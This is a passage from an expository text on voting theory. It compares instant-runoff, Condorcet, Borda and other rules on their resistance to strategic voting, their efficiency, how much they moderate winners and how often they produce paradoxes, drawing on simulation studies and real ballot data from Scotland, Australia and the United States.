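Burying also works against many Condorcet methods. If B's supporters report B>C>A, C now beats A by 54 to 46, while A still beats B by 52 to 48 and B beats C, which creates a cycle. The Simpson–Kramer method then elects B, whose worst defeat is the smallest. The Condorcet–Hare rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner otherwise, still elects A.

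The advantage reverses in the electorate of 41 voters at 0, 20 at 3 and 39 at 10. IRV elects C, but the 41 voters, who prefer B to C, can elect B by ranking her first. Condorcet–Hare elects B, but the 39 voters can report C>A>B, which creates a cycle that IRV resolves by electing C. No group can overturn the Borda result. Which rule resists strategy best therefore depends on which kind of electorate is more common.

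### Fifty-four rules and six sources of electorates

Green-Armytage and colleagues ran this comparison on a large scale, with three candidates in every election. Most of their 54 rules belong to four families of eleven. The rules in each family give 1 point for first place, 0 for last and a value for second that ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The first family elects the candidate with the most points, and the second eliminates the one with the fewest and then holds a majority vote between the other two. The remaining two families do the same but elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The other ten rules include approval voting, score voting and a random ballot, which elects the first choice of one voter picked by chance.

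Besides impartial culture, IAC and the spatial models with one and eight dimensions, the simulations used two series of surveys in which respondents rate politicians. The German Politbarometer supplied 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, and the American National Election Studies supplied data from ten presidential election years. Every set of three politicians in a survey became one election, which gave 126,637 German elections and 847 American ones. The ratings served as utilities.

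For each election and rule, the program found the sincere winner and then looked for another candidate whose supporters could elect her by changing their ballots in any way. A candidate's supporters here are all the voters who prefer her to the winner. The resistance score is the percentage of elections in which no such candidate exists. The efficiency score is the percentage in which sincere ballots elect the utilitarian winner. These are results from the German survey:

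| Rule | Resistance to strategy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 100 | 51.8 |
| IRV | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Condorcet–Hare | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| Simpson–Kramer | 84.6 | 95.2 |
| Plurality | 77.5 | 90.3 |
| Black's procedure | 76.9 | 95.2 |
| Approval voting | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Score voting, stretched ballots | 70.3 | 95.5 |
| Coombs | 65.7 | 94.9 |
| Borda count | 62.3 | 95.4 |
| Antiplurality | 55.1 | 87.7 |
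| Score voting, original ratings | 18.1 | 100 |

The rules differ far more in resistance to manipulation than in efficiency. Condorcet–Hare is about a third of a point less efficient than score voting with stretched ballots but 28 points more resistant. Score voting with the original ratings has perfect efficiency by construction, but it is the easiest rule to manipulate, because a voter who honestly rates two candidates close together can always exaggerate the gap.

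Two theorems explain why IRV and Condorcet–Hare have the same resistance score. Green-Armytage and his co-authors proved that, with three candidates, whenever some group can manipulate IRV, some group can also manipulate Condorcet–Hare, as in the electorate at 0, 3 and 10. The second theorem covers the reverse. It applies to any rule under which a majority that knows the other ballots can always elect whomever it likes, which includes nearly every rule in the study. Changing such a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one never makes an election manipulable if it wasn't already.

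Suppose a rule elects A and no group can profitably change the result. Then no majority prefers another candidate B to A, because that majority could have elected B. No other candidate can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so A also wins under the modified rule. Voters who prefer B to A already rank B above A, so they cannot make B the Condorcet winner by changing their ballots. They could not elect B under the original rule either, so they cannot elect B under the modified rule.

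### Where the source of the electorate matters

Apart from the random ballot, IRV and Condorcet–Hare are the rules most resistant to strategy in both surveys, in the eight-dimensional spatial model and under IAC. In the one-dimensional model, however, the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the antiplurality winner otherwise is more resistant than either.

Impartial culture is an outlier in a different way, because groups can manipulate many of the rules in almost every election with 99 voters. Only a handful of votes separates the candidates, and dozens of voters would gain from a change. Rules similar to IRV are among the main exceptions. Across all 54 rules, scores for resistance to manipulation under impartial culture correlate at only 0.57 with those from the German survey and 0.62 with those from the American one. For IAC the correlations are 0.98 and 0.97. IAC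 has no more political content than impartial culture, but it produces elections with clear winners, which seems to be what matters for strategy.

The efficiency ranking also depends on the source. In five of the six sources, a rule that adds up points had the highest efficiency among ranked-ballot rules, although it only tied for first in the American survey. In the one-dimensional model, every points rule had lower efficiency than every Condorcet method.

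A resistance score is based on opportunities for strategic voting, defined broadly. The group may be of any size, knows every other ballot, coordinates perfectly and faces no response from opposing voters. Green-Armytage and his co-authors say that how often voters would use these opportunities, and how much harm that would do, is a separate and harder question. They studied only three-candidate elections, but they cite Green-Armytage's earlier work as evidence that the ranking of the rules changes little with more candidates.

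### Strategic voting can raise total utility

Borda reportedly told critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Lehtinen (2007) simulated elections under the rule and found that strategic voters elect the utilitarian winner more often than sincere voters do.

His voters act individually on imperfect information. Each election has 201 voters, three candidates and rankings drawn from impartial culture. Each voter sees every candidate's Borda total plus a random error. In the noisiest runs the error has a standard deviation of 16 points, which makes the error in the gap between two candidates slightly larger than the typical gap itself. The voter uses these totals to calculate the probability that each candidate will finish ahead of each other one, without considering how other voters might misreport.

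She then weighs two kinds of insincere ballot. She can bury her second choice to help her favourite, or rank her second choice first to stop the candidate she likes least. For burying, Lehtinen uses this formula, where p is the probability that her favourite finishes ahead of her second choice:

Expected gain = [1 − 2|p − 1/2|] × (utility of favourite − utility of second choice)

The bracket equals 1 when the two candidates are equally likely to beat each other and 0 when the result between them is certain. The expected loss depends on the chance that burying elects the voter's last choice. Suppose a voter's utilities for the three candidates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. She thinks her favourite has a 70% chance of beating her second choice and an 80% chance of beating her last choice, and that her second choice has a 70% chance of beating her last choice. Her expected gain from burying her second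 choice is 0.24 and her expected loss is about 0.04, so she buries that candidate.

A voter who likes her second choice almost as much as her favourite has little to gain from burying that candidate and more to gain from promoting them. A candidate with broad support therefore gains many strategic votes and loses few, so the ballots reflect how strongly voters feel, which sincere rankings leave out. The improvement was largest when some candidates were typically well liked by the voters who ranked them second and others were not.

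Lehtinen varied how large an expected gain had to be before a voter voted strategically. At the setting he considers most realistic, 10–12% of voters did so. With no threshold, 60–62% did, and strategic voting then lowered efficiency in the runs where strength of feeling was almost unrelated to the rankings. Noisier signals reduced the benefit of strategic voting only slightly.

In the same simulations, strategic voters elected the Condorcet winner less often than sincere voters did in every comparison, so the verdict reverses if that is the standard. Lehtinen defends the utilitarian standard by arguing that if strength of feeling affects how people vote in a model, it should also count in judging the result. Critics can reply that this assumes one voter's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, which they doubt. Lehtinen reports that his conclusion held when he changed the scales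 he used to compare voters.

His results partly support the usual suspicion of burying. When burying was the only strategy available, it raised total utility only if strength of feeling was closely tied to the rankings. Compromising, or promoting a second choice, helped in every case, and it is the only useful strategy under plurality. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, found that strategic voting makes plurality elect the utilitarian winner significantly more often, while approval voting does fairly well whether voters are sincere or strategic. Simulations with sincere voters may therefore exaggerate how poorly plurality performs.

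The benefit of strategic voting depends on strategic voters being spread across the electorate. In the one-dimensional, two-party model in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022), welfare was lowest when only one party's voters were strategic. It was highest when everyone was, since the second party's voters then had a reason to back a more moderate candidate. Lehtinen found little harm under the Borda count when voters with one particular ranking stayed sincere. But his simulations used impartial culture, which has no parties, so they can't show what happens when a whole camp is more strategic than its opponents.

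Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that strategic voting undermines the practice of judging rules by the criteria they satisfy. One of his examples, with 19 voters, uses the criterion that balanced cycles of voters should cancel out. When everyone votes sincerely, the Borda count satisfies this criterion and the Kemeny rule, a Condorcet method, does not. When a few of these voters are strategic, the reverse holds for their results. He has no general proof, and one rule could still violate a criterion much less often than another, a difference that simulations can measure.

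### Ballots that leave candidates out

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, built the state electorates described earlier, in most of which IRV winners were on average much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, to place voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5. They gave self-described strong Democrats random positions between −0.5 and −0.3 and weaker Democrats random positions between −0.3 and −0.1. People who leaned to neither party went in the middle, and Republicans went in the mirror-image positions to Democrats.

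Foley's summary of a draft on the Election Law Blog reports that Condorcet winners tended to be closer to the median voter than IRV winners in every state. The gap was much wider in states with two peaks of voters than in those with one. Atkinson and his co-authors conclude that IRV does least to moderate outcomes in the polarised states where reformers most want it to.

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, by David McCune and seven co-authors, keeps this design but changes the voters. The three clusters mentioned earlier come from seven possible answers about ideology, from "very liberal" to "very conservative". To test a more polarised electorate, McCune and his co-authors also built a two-peaked version by moving middle-of-the-road respondents towards the party they identified with.

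They then ran 100,000 elections per state under each of several kinds of voter behaviour:

- **Distance truncation.** A voter ranks only candidates within 0.26 of her position in four-candidate elections, or 0.37 in three-candidate ones. They chose these limits so that about a third of voters rank a single candidate, as in real American elections.
- **Random truncation.** With four candidates, 34% of voters, chosen by chance, rank only one candidate and another 20% rank two.
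- **Abstention.** A voter stays at home unless some candidate is within 0.14 of her.
- **Noise.** Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter across all states and the District of Columbia, with four candidates and two-peaked electorates. The last column combines distance truncation, abstention and noise.

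| Rule | Full ballots | Distance truncation | Random truncation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.173 |
| Bucklin | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.110 | 0.163 |
| Borda count | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.166 |
| IRV | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| Plurality | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 |

Bucklin's rule counts first choices, then adds second choices, then third, and so on until some candidate appears on a majority of ballots. It elects the candidate who appears on the most ballots at that point.

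With full ballots, IRV winners are 41% farther from the median than Condorcet winners. The gap falls to 3% under distance truncation, 18% under random truncation and 6% in the combined model. Changing the survey question has a smaller effect. In the three-cluster electorates, the gap is 30% with full ballots and 6% under distance truncation.

Truncation closes the gap because it makes Condorcet winners more extreme but hardly moves IRV winners. In the example with 100 voters at 0, 3 and 10, B beats C by 61 to 39 on full ballots and is the Condorcet winner. If the 41 voters at 0 rank only A, their ballots no longer count for B against C, so C beats B by 39 to 20 and becomes the Condorcet winner on the ballots. IRV elects C either way, because it never uses those voters' lower choices.

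Whether a Condorcet method has made a mistake depends on why those voters stopped ranking. Under linear utility, they care as much as anyone about the difference between B at 3 and C at 5, and their incomplete ballots fail to record a majority of 61 for B. Under a narrow Gaussian utility function, they are almost indifferent between two distant candidates, so ignoring their preference loses very little utility. Evidence that Californian conservatives leave contests between two Democrats blank fits the Gaussian case, though voters who didn't know the candidates would also leave them blank.

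The distance limits are a modelling choice. McCune and his co-authors acknowledge that a voter who is close to one candidate and far from the others might still rank them all, to make sure the one she dislikes most comes last. They know of no thorough study of why voters stop ranking candidates early, so they can't say whether distance limits or random truncation is more realistic. The two assumptions lead to quite different conclusions about how much more moderate Condorcet winners are.

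The shape of the electorate also still matters. With two-peaked electorates and four candidates, distance truncation removes Michigan's gap of 41% but only reduces Alaska's from 36% to 9%. Under the combined model, Bucklin's winners are closest to the median on average in 29 states, Borda's in 21 and IRV's in one, counting the District of Columbia as a state. No Condorcet method comes first in any state.

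In the three-cluster combined model for Michigan, IRV and the Condorcet method had similar average distances but chose different winners in about 35% of elections. IRV more often chose someone in the middle or slightly to the left, and the Condorcet method more often chose someone slightly to the right.

Voters can also leave candidates unranked for strategic reasons. Alaska held a special election for the US House in 2022 under IRV, with Mary Peltola on the left, Nick Begich between the two and Sarah Palin on the right. Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first. McCune and his co-authors calculate that if about 8,500 more Palin supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner according to the ballots cast. Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, and 36% of them did so. Under a Condorcet method, candidates on both sides of a centrist would have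 a stronger reason to ask their supporters to do this.

### Which voters are worth courting

Candidates also respond to the rule. To become the Condorcet winner in the electorate of 100, C needs 12 of the 41 voters at 0 to rank her above B. Under a Condorcet method, she therefore has good reason to campaign among voters whose first choice is A. Under IRV, these voters' ballots never transfer because A reaches the final count, so campaigning among them helps her only if she can become their first choice.

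Marcus Ogren's *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) measures this effect by simulating how much a candidate gains from winning over different voters. Ogren found that candidates have reason to appeal to a wider range of voters under IRV than under plurality, but still gain much more from pleasing their base than from reaching voters in opposing factions. Condorcet methods and STAR voting gave the most balanced incentives. The differences between rules grew with the number of candidates and shrank when voters were strategic.

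Some candidates can help their supporters by not running. In the electorate at 0, 3 and 10, IRV elects C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 61 to 39, which A's 41 supporters prefer. When there is a Condorcet winner, Condorcet–Hare elects her, and removing any other candidate leaves the result unchanged, so no candidate can help their supporters by withdrawing. Green-Armytage and his co-authors regard this as a further advantage of Condorcet–Hare over IRV.

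### A moderate who can move

Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, analyse IRV with a candidate who picks her position. Half the voters are left of 0 and half are right of it, and she faces two rivals, one drawn at random from the voters in each half. If she stands at 0, as a moderate, she gets the first-choice votes of everyone closer to her than to either rival. She wins if she survives the first count.

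Polarisation affects the centrist candidate in two ways. Voters who move outwards are less likely to rank her first, but her rivals, who come from the same population, also move outwards and leave her more room. Suppose the voters on one side are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her expected share of their first preferences is then 25%. If the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 move to between 0.75 and 1, her expected share on that side rises to 28%. If half of the voters between 0 and 0.5 move beyond 0.5 instead, it falls to 16%. Both changes make the electorate more extreme, but only the second leaves fewer voters near the centre, and Atkinson and Ganz interpret American survey data as closer to that case.

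They then allow the moderate to stand anywhere between her rivals, and find that as polarisation grows she must take more extreme positions to win. Moving towards one rival shifts the stretch of the line on which she is the nearest candidate away from the empty centre and into a camp, without widening it.

How far the moderate must move from the centre depends on how spread out the camps are. Suppose two equal camps are normally distributed around −1 and 1, with one rival at −1.3 and the other at 1.3. If each camp has a standard deviation of 0.70, so that the camps overlap, the moderate must stand about 0.34 from the centre to survive the first count and win. If the standard deviation is 0.25, she must stand about 0.70 from it, most of the way to the middle of a camp. At 0 she would lose in both cases. If the rivals stand at −1 and 1 instead, she cannot win from any position between them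 with either standard deviation.

IRV may still improve on plurality in this model. Atkinson and Ganz show that when the moderate is at 0, IRV's winner is never farther from the median than plurality's. When one party becomes more extreme than the other, IRV tends to favour the less extreme one.

When candidates choose their positions, their dispersion, which Merrill set by hand, depends partly on the voting rule. A Condorcet method rewards candidates for moving towards the median, and if they all do, the field ends up tightly grouped. IRV gives a moderate a reason to leave the centre. Merrill's simulations compare the two rules on the same candidates, and IRV's Condorcet efficiency is lowest when the candidates are close together, but under IRV fewer candidates might choose to cluster that way. McCune and his co-authors add that a field crowded around the median could leave voters with nearly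 indistinguishable choices and make cycles more likely. It could also discourage a third or fourth candidate from entering.

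## How well each model matches records of real ballots

Merrill's spatial electorates gave IRV a Condorcet efficiency of 97% under one set of assumptions and 34% under another. Records of real rankings can help show which assumptions resemble actual elections, but they can't replace simulation, because the failures that distinguish good rules are rare. *Empirical Analyses of a Spatial Model of Voter Preferences* (2016) argues for generating artificial data with the same statistical character as real election data, since a very rare paradox may still matter and nobody has enough ballots to measure it. A failure that happens once in a thousand elections would turn up about twice in the collection of 1,854 elections that McCune and Wilson used.

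### Twelve models against real rankings

Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, tested how accurately twelve models describe real rankings of three candidates, using one set of data from actual elections and one from surveys. They judged each model by whether the elections it generates are distributed like the real ones, not by whether it can explain any particular result.

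An election with three candidates can be described by six numbers, the shares of voters with each ranking. Impartial culture makes these shares far too equal, so its elections are near-ties. IAC produces elections with clear favourites, but a large share for A>B>C affects the expected shares of the other five rankings equally. In real elections, if many voters rank A>B>C, one would expect many others to rank B>A>C or A>C>B and few to rank C>B>A.

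A two-dimensional spatial model described the ballot data far better than any other model from earlier simulation studies. *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014) describes the model, in which the three candidates are the corners of a triangle and voters follow a round normal distribution. For each pair of candidates, the points equally far from both form a line. The three lines cross at one point and divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. Rankings in neighbouring wedges differ only by a swap of two adjacent candidates, so a popular ranking tends to have popular neighbours.

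The model reduces to impartial culture when the lines cross exactly at the centre of the electorate and are evenly spaced, so that each wedge holds a sixth of the voters and every two-way contest is a tie. Contests become more lopsided as the crossing point moves away from the centre. Plassmann and Tideman chose the distribution of this distance to match real data, and its typical value is about 0.6 standard deviations of the voters' positions. At that distance, with evenly spaced lines, the most lopsided of the three contests ends between 70–30 and 73–27, and the closest between 50–50 and 62–38.

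In nearly all the three-candidate results that Plassmann and Tideman had seen, every candidate was the last choice of some voters. A one-dimensional spatial model does not fit these results, because in it nobody ranks the middle candidate last.

Even the two-dimensional model needed help. When simulated voters drew their rankings independently from the six shares, the results varied less than real ones do. Plassmann and Tideman therefore added extra random variation to the shares in each election:

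Variance of a ranking's share = p(1 − p) × (ψ + n) ÷ [n(ψ + 1)]

Here p is the share that the spatial model predicts, n is the number of voters, and ψ = 330 gave the best match. As n grows, the variance of the share approaches p(1 − p)/331, so the result among a million voters is about as unpredictable as the result in a random sample of 331 people. When the spatial model predicts a tie between two candidates, each would typically finish almost three percentage points from 50%. The best-fitting model is a spatial model with a sizeable error, which represents influences other than the positions.

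Plassmann and Tideman use the spatial model only because it reproduces the distribution of real tallies. They do not defend it as an account of how people decide, and they note that Henry and Mourifié rejected it in that role. They also assume that the same distribution applies to a committee of 11 and an electorate of a million.

### Paradoxes in elections that resemble real ones

Plassmann and Tideman then simulated a million elections at each of 16 electorate sizes, from 10 voters to 1,000,001, and applied 14 rules to each election. The next table compares their results with the values that the two benchmarks approach as the electorate grows. Each figure is the percentage of elections in which a Condorcet winner exists but the rule does not elect that candidate.

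| Rule | Impartial culture | IAC | Calibrated model, 101 voters | Calibrated model, 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 24.3 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Antiplurality | 24.3 | 37.0 | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| Borda count | 9.9 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Both benchmarks greatly exaggerate the failure rates, and impartial culture also misses the large gap between plurality and antiplurality. IAC puts the three rules in the right order, but plurality fails only a third more often than Borda under IAC, compared with about 70% more often in the largest elections of the calibrated model.

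IRV and Coombs each failed in only about 0.3% of the largest elections, far less often than in Merrill's spatial electorates. Part of the difference is that Merrill had five candidates, but the arrangement of the candidates also matters. A centre squeeze needs a central candidate who is almost directly between her rivals, and three candidates nearly in a line have a crossing point far from all of them. For example, if the rivals stand half a standard deviation to the left and right of the centre and the central candidate is 0.1 standard deviations above it, she gets about 20% of first places and IRV eliminates her, though she would beat either rival. The crossing point is then 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and it is that far out in only about 2% of the calibrated model's elections.

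The figures depend on which voters' rankings a model is fitted to. Plassmann and Tideman cite a 1993 study by Hal Stern, who fitted a model to the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association (APA). In that model, with three candidates and 201 voters, plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner 13.4% of the time, twice the rate in the calibrated model with 101 voters. Plurality, Borda and Coombs ranked in the same order in both models.

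Failing to elect a Condorcet winner is one of ten anomalies that Plassmann and Tideman counted. The others include ties, the election of a Condorcet loser, a candidate losing because of extra support, and a winner who would have lost if one of the losing candidates had not run. With 1,000,001 voters, at least one anomaly occurred in 13.8% of elections under antiplurality, 10.9% under Bucklin's rule, 4.6% under plurality, 2.7% under Borda and 0.4% under IRV. The figure was 0.09% for all seven Condorcet methods.

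That last number nearly equals the rate of majority cycles, which Plassmann and Tideman put at 0.085% in very large electorates. The spatial part of the model can't produce a cycle, because when voters are spread evenly in every direction around a centre, the majority always prefers the candidate nearer that centre. Every cycle in the largest simulated elections therefore comes from the added random variation, and the rate depends on the estimate of ψ.

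Most of the comparison covers only paradoxes that one voter can cause by changing or withholding her ballot. In a large electorate, one voter can almost never change the result, but a group can do so more often. With 100 voters, some group could have gained by leaving candidates off its ballots in about 45% of elections under antiplurality and more than 10% under Borda, Bucklin and Coombs. IRV is immune to this because it does not count a voter's lower choices while her favourite is still in the race.

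Plassmann and Tideman favour Black's procedure, mainly because it rarely ties. With 10 voters it tied in 6.5% of elections, against 21% for IRV. A companion study, *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?* (Tideman and Plassmann 2014), examines how often the 14 rules elect the best candidate. Black's procedure tended to do better than the others, especially with few voters, while Bucklin, plurality and antiplurality tended to do worse, especially with many. Black's procedure, a Condorcet method, does well here partly because of the model, since the Condorcet and utilitarian standards can hardly conflict when the electorate is round and normal.

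### Condorcet winners in real elections

McCune and Wilson assembled ballots from 1,128 Scottish local elections, 401 American elections and 325 Australian elections, mostly for local councils in New South Wales. The American ballots come from cities such as Minneapolis, Oakland and New York, federal elections in Alaska and Maine, and 27 APA elections. Most of the data come from an earlier project at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, which believes its analysis of such elections is the largest ever.

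Few of these elections had exactly three candidates, so McCune and Wilson ran IRV until three were left and then studied the rankings of those three. Fewer than 19 of the 1,854 elections (under 1%) lacked a Condorcet winner. Impartial culture predicts about 163 such elections, IAC about 116, and the calibrated spatial model one or two.

Cutting each field to three makes a Condorcet winner more likely, because a candidate then has only two rivals to beat. It can also leave out a candidate who would have beaten all three finalists but whom IRV eliminated earlier. The comparison with the three-candidate models is still fair if the last three candidates are typical of three-way races.

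One exception is the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. With three candidates left, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. IRV eliminated Gordon. Of his ballots, 1,177 went to Worlobah, 801 went to Arab and 822 listed neither, so Worlobah won by 4,056 to 4,037. But Gordon would have beaten Worlobah head to head, and Arab would have beaten Gordon, so the three formed a cycle. The cycle arose from a nearly even three-way split, which is typical of elections generated by impartial culture.

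The psychologist Michel Regenwetter has long argued that theorists worry too much about cycles. He and his colleagues found little sign of them in election surveys from the United States, France and Germany. In a 2007 study of APA presidential elections, in which members rank five candidates, they found that the Condorcet, Borda and plurality methods agreed closely, especially on the best and worst candidates. The researchers consider sampling error a more serious problem than cycles. If 51% of a population prefer A to B, a random sample of 1,000 people will show a majority for B about 26% of the time.

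Rankings outside politics show much the same. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel combined theory and simulation with data from 314 real elections and 11 million artificial ones derived from Netflix users' film ratings. They concluded that although some Condorcet methods can elect a Condorcet loser when there is a cycle, the problem has no practical relevance. However, how often removing a losing candidate changed the winner depended heavily on the rule and the source of the preferences.

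### The map of elections

The tests so far compare models one statistic at a time. In 2020, Stanisław Szufa, Piotr Faliszewski and colleagues proposed comparing whole elections on a map. They generated 800 elections from various models, calculated the distance between every pair, and plotted the elections as points on a plane, with similar elections close together.

Their distance uses the percentage of voters who put each candidate in each place. In the electorate of 41 voters at 0, 20 at 3 and 39 at 10, candidate A is first on 41% of ballots, second on none and last on 59%. Turning A's record into an even split of thirds means moving 7.7% of the voters from first place to second and 25.7% from last place to second. Each percentage point moved by one place adds one unit to the distance, so A contributes 33.3. The method sums these contributions over all candidates. Because names don't matter,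 it pairs the candidates of the two elections in whichever way gives the smallest sum.

In a 2021 paper, Niclas Boehmer and colleagues added four landmarks to the map. At "identity", all voters have the same ranking. At "uniformity", each candidate appears equally often in each position. At "antagonism", half the voters have one ranking and the other half have its reverse. At "stratification", all voters agree on which half of the candidates is better but rank at random within each half.

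The table gives the distance for several three-candidate elections as a percentage of the distance between identity and uniformity. The Alaska row uses the ballots from the 2022 special election. The calculation follows McCune and Wilson's method for ballots that rank only one candidate, splitting them in the same proportions as complete ballots with the same first choice.

| Election | From uniformity | From antagonism | From identity |
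|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture, very many voters | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| One dimension, normal voters, candidates at −1, 0 and 1 | 29 | 29 | 84 |
| Alaska, 2022 | 25 | 26 | 85 |
| 100 voters at 0, 3 and 10 | 35 | 22 | 77 |
| A third each of A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Impartial culture is at uniformity, apart from random variation. With 100 voters, this variation typically puts an election about 8% as far from uniformity as identity is, and with 10,000 voters less than 1%. The spatial election lies between uniformity and antagonism, because voters on opposite sides of the centre rank the outer candidates in opposite orders. Alaska's election is close to the spatial election, at a distance of 12, even though the model uses no data from Alaska.

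On larger collections of real data, the best match was instead a rescaled version of the Mallows model, which Boehmer and his co-authors found captured real-life elections particularly well. Their data included sports results and consumer surveys as well as political elections. The Mallows model has one reference ranking, so it suits cases such as skating competitions, where judges largely agree on who is best. This finding doesn't contradict Tideman and Plassmann's, since the two projects used different data, numbers of candidates and measures of fit.

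The last row of the table shows a weakness of the map for comparing voting rules. The election with three rotating rankings has exactly the same position as impartial culture, since each candidate is first, second and last equally often. But it always has a majority cycle, while a large impartial-culture election has one only 8.8% of the time. The distance ignores how each ballot ranks the candidates relative to each other, which decides the two-way contests. Two elections at the same position can therefore have different Condorcet winners, or none.

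### How often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates

McCune and Wilson measured how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates under impartial culture, IAC and spatial models, and in real ballots, so their results can show where the models go wrong. They used several definitions of "weakest": the candidate with the lowest Borda score (the Borda loser), the candidate who finishes last under Bucklin's rule, the candidate with the most last places and, where positions exist, the candidate with the lowest total utility. IRV can never elect a Condorcet loser, who would lose the final count, or the candidate with the fewest first places, whom it eliminates.

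The exact rates for the Borda loser are 1.8% under IAC and 2.8% under impartial culture. They differ partly because a candidate with a majority of first places can't be the Borda loser, and such majorities are common under IAC but almost never occur under impartial culture. With V voters, three candidates share 3V points, so the lowest score is at most V, while a majority of first places, at two points each, is worth more than V.

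McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 elections for each spatial model. The camps in the table's polarised models have a standard deviation of 0.5. In two dimensions, each axis has its own pair of camps. Each entry is the percentage of elections in which IRV elects that kind of weak candidate when all ballots are complete.

| Elections | Borda loser | Last under Bucklin | Most last places | Lowest utility |
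|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | – |
| IAC | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 | – |
| One dimension, single peak | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One dimension, equal camps | 8.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| One dimension, 60–40 camps | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Two dimensions, single peak | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Two dimensions, equal camps | 12.1 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Two dimensions, 60–40 camps | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
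| Australia | 0.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 | – |
| Scotland | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 | – |
| United States | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | – |

A one-dimensional model is wrong for at least some real elections. When voters rank candidates by distance along a line, IRV can't elect the candidate with the most last places or the one who finishes last under Bucklin's rule. Yet IRV elected such a candidate in every collection of real elections. Some of these cases arose from filling in incomplete ballots. With the ballots as cast, none of the Australian winners and only two of the American winners finished last under Bucklin's rule. One of the two was Worlobah in Minneapolis, where the majority cycle also rules out a one-dimensional model.

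No model matches every column. Impartial culture gives higher rates than almost all the real data. The two-dimensional model with a single peak is close to the American and Australian rates for Borda losers but too low for the other measures. McCune and Wilson point out that theoretical models usually make IRV look much worse than real ballots do. For example, models predict that candidates will lose because of extra support far more often than they do in practice. The models don't consistently overestimate how often weak candidates win.

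### Why equal camps stand out

The Borda loser wins 9% to 12% of the time when the camps are the same size, but rarely when one is larger. The reason is a centre squeeze in which two candidates share a camp. For example, B might have the left-hand camp to herself while A and the more moderate C share the right-hand camp.

| | Nearly equal camps | 60–40 camps |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with B>C>A | 49 | 40 |
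| Voters with A>C>B | 36 | 42 |
| Voters with C>A>B | 15 | 18 |
| Borda points, A | **87** | 102 |
| Borda points, B | 98 | **80** |
| Borda points, C | 115 | 118 |

In both columns, C is the Condorcet winner, IRV eliminates C first, and A beats B in the final count. When the camps are nearly equal, A wins narrowly but has the lowest Borda score, because the whole opposing camp ranks A last and some of A's own camp prefer C. In the other column, B has the lowest score because its camp is smaller. Simulations with two exactly equal camps therefore produce the highest rates, but few real electorates are so evenly divided.

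McCune and Wilson repeated the simulations with incomplete ballots, giving each voter a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate. With equal camps in two dimensions, the share of Borda losers elected fell from 12.1% to 0.3% when unranked candidates shared the remaining points, while the share of lowest-utility candidates elected rose from 2.7% to 21.2%.

Both can happen in the same example. If 5 of C's 15 supporters rank nobody else, A gets only 46 votes in the final count and B wins with 49. B isn't the Borda loser. But if the electorate is symmetric, A must be closer to the centre than B to have beaten B on complete ballots, so B is the farthest of the three from the centre and has the lowest total utility.

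McCune and Wilson's 21.2% figure can't be compared with real data because ballots don't record utilities. It also assumes linear utility, the only form they tried. A narrow Gaussian utility function can reverse the conclusion about IRV when voters form separate camps. They suggest testing other measures of utility in future work.

In simulations with the two-dimensional models, plurality was much more likely than IRV to elect the candidate with the lowest utility. The Condorcet method tested generally did only slightly better than IRV, except in highly polarised electorates, and the two were about equal when many voters ranked only one candidate. The Condorcet method had a clear advantage in avoiding Borda losers, because a Condorcet winner can't have the lowest Borda score when ballots are complete.

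### Ballots shaped by their own rules

The voting rule in force influences who runs, how parties campaign and how voters fill in their ballots. Under IRV in Alaska, for example, Palin asked her supporters to rank only her. Past ballots are therefore not a neutral sample of what voters want, and a record of IRV elections may not show what would happen under another rule.

The Scottish ballots show how large such effects can be. Most Scottish local elections fill three or four seats at once, so a party often runs several candidates. McCune and Wilson reanalysed the same ballots after keeping only each party's strongest candidate. The share of IRV winners who had the most last-place votes fell from 9.0% to 3.4%, and the share who finished last under Bucklin's rule fell from 5.5% to 3.3%.

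Surveys avoid part of the problem, because respondents who rate politicians have no reason to vote tactically. But respondents can rate only the politicians that the existing system has produced. Condorcet winners are nearly universal in settings as different as Scottish councils, Australian towns, American cities and a professional association. This is reassuring, because it is unlikely that the rules in every one of them removed the cycles.

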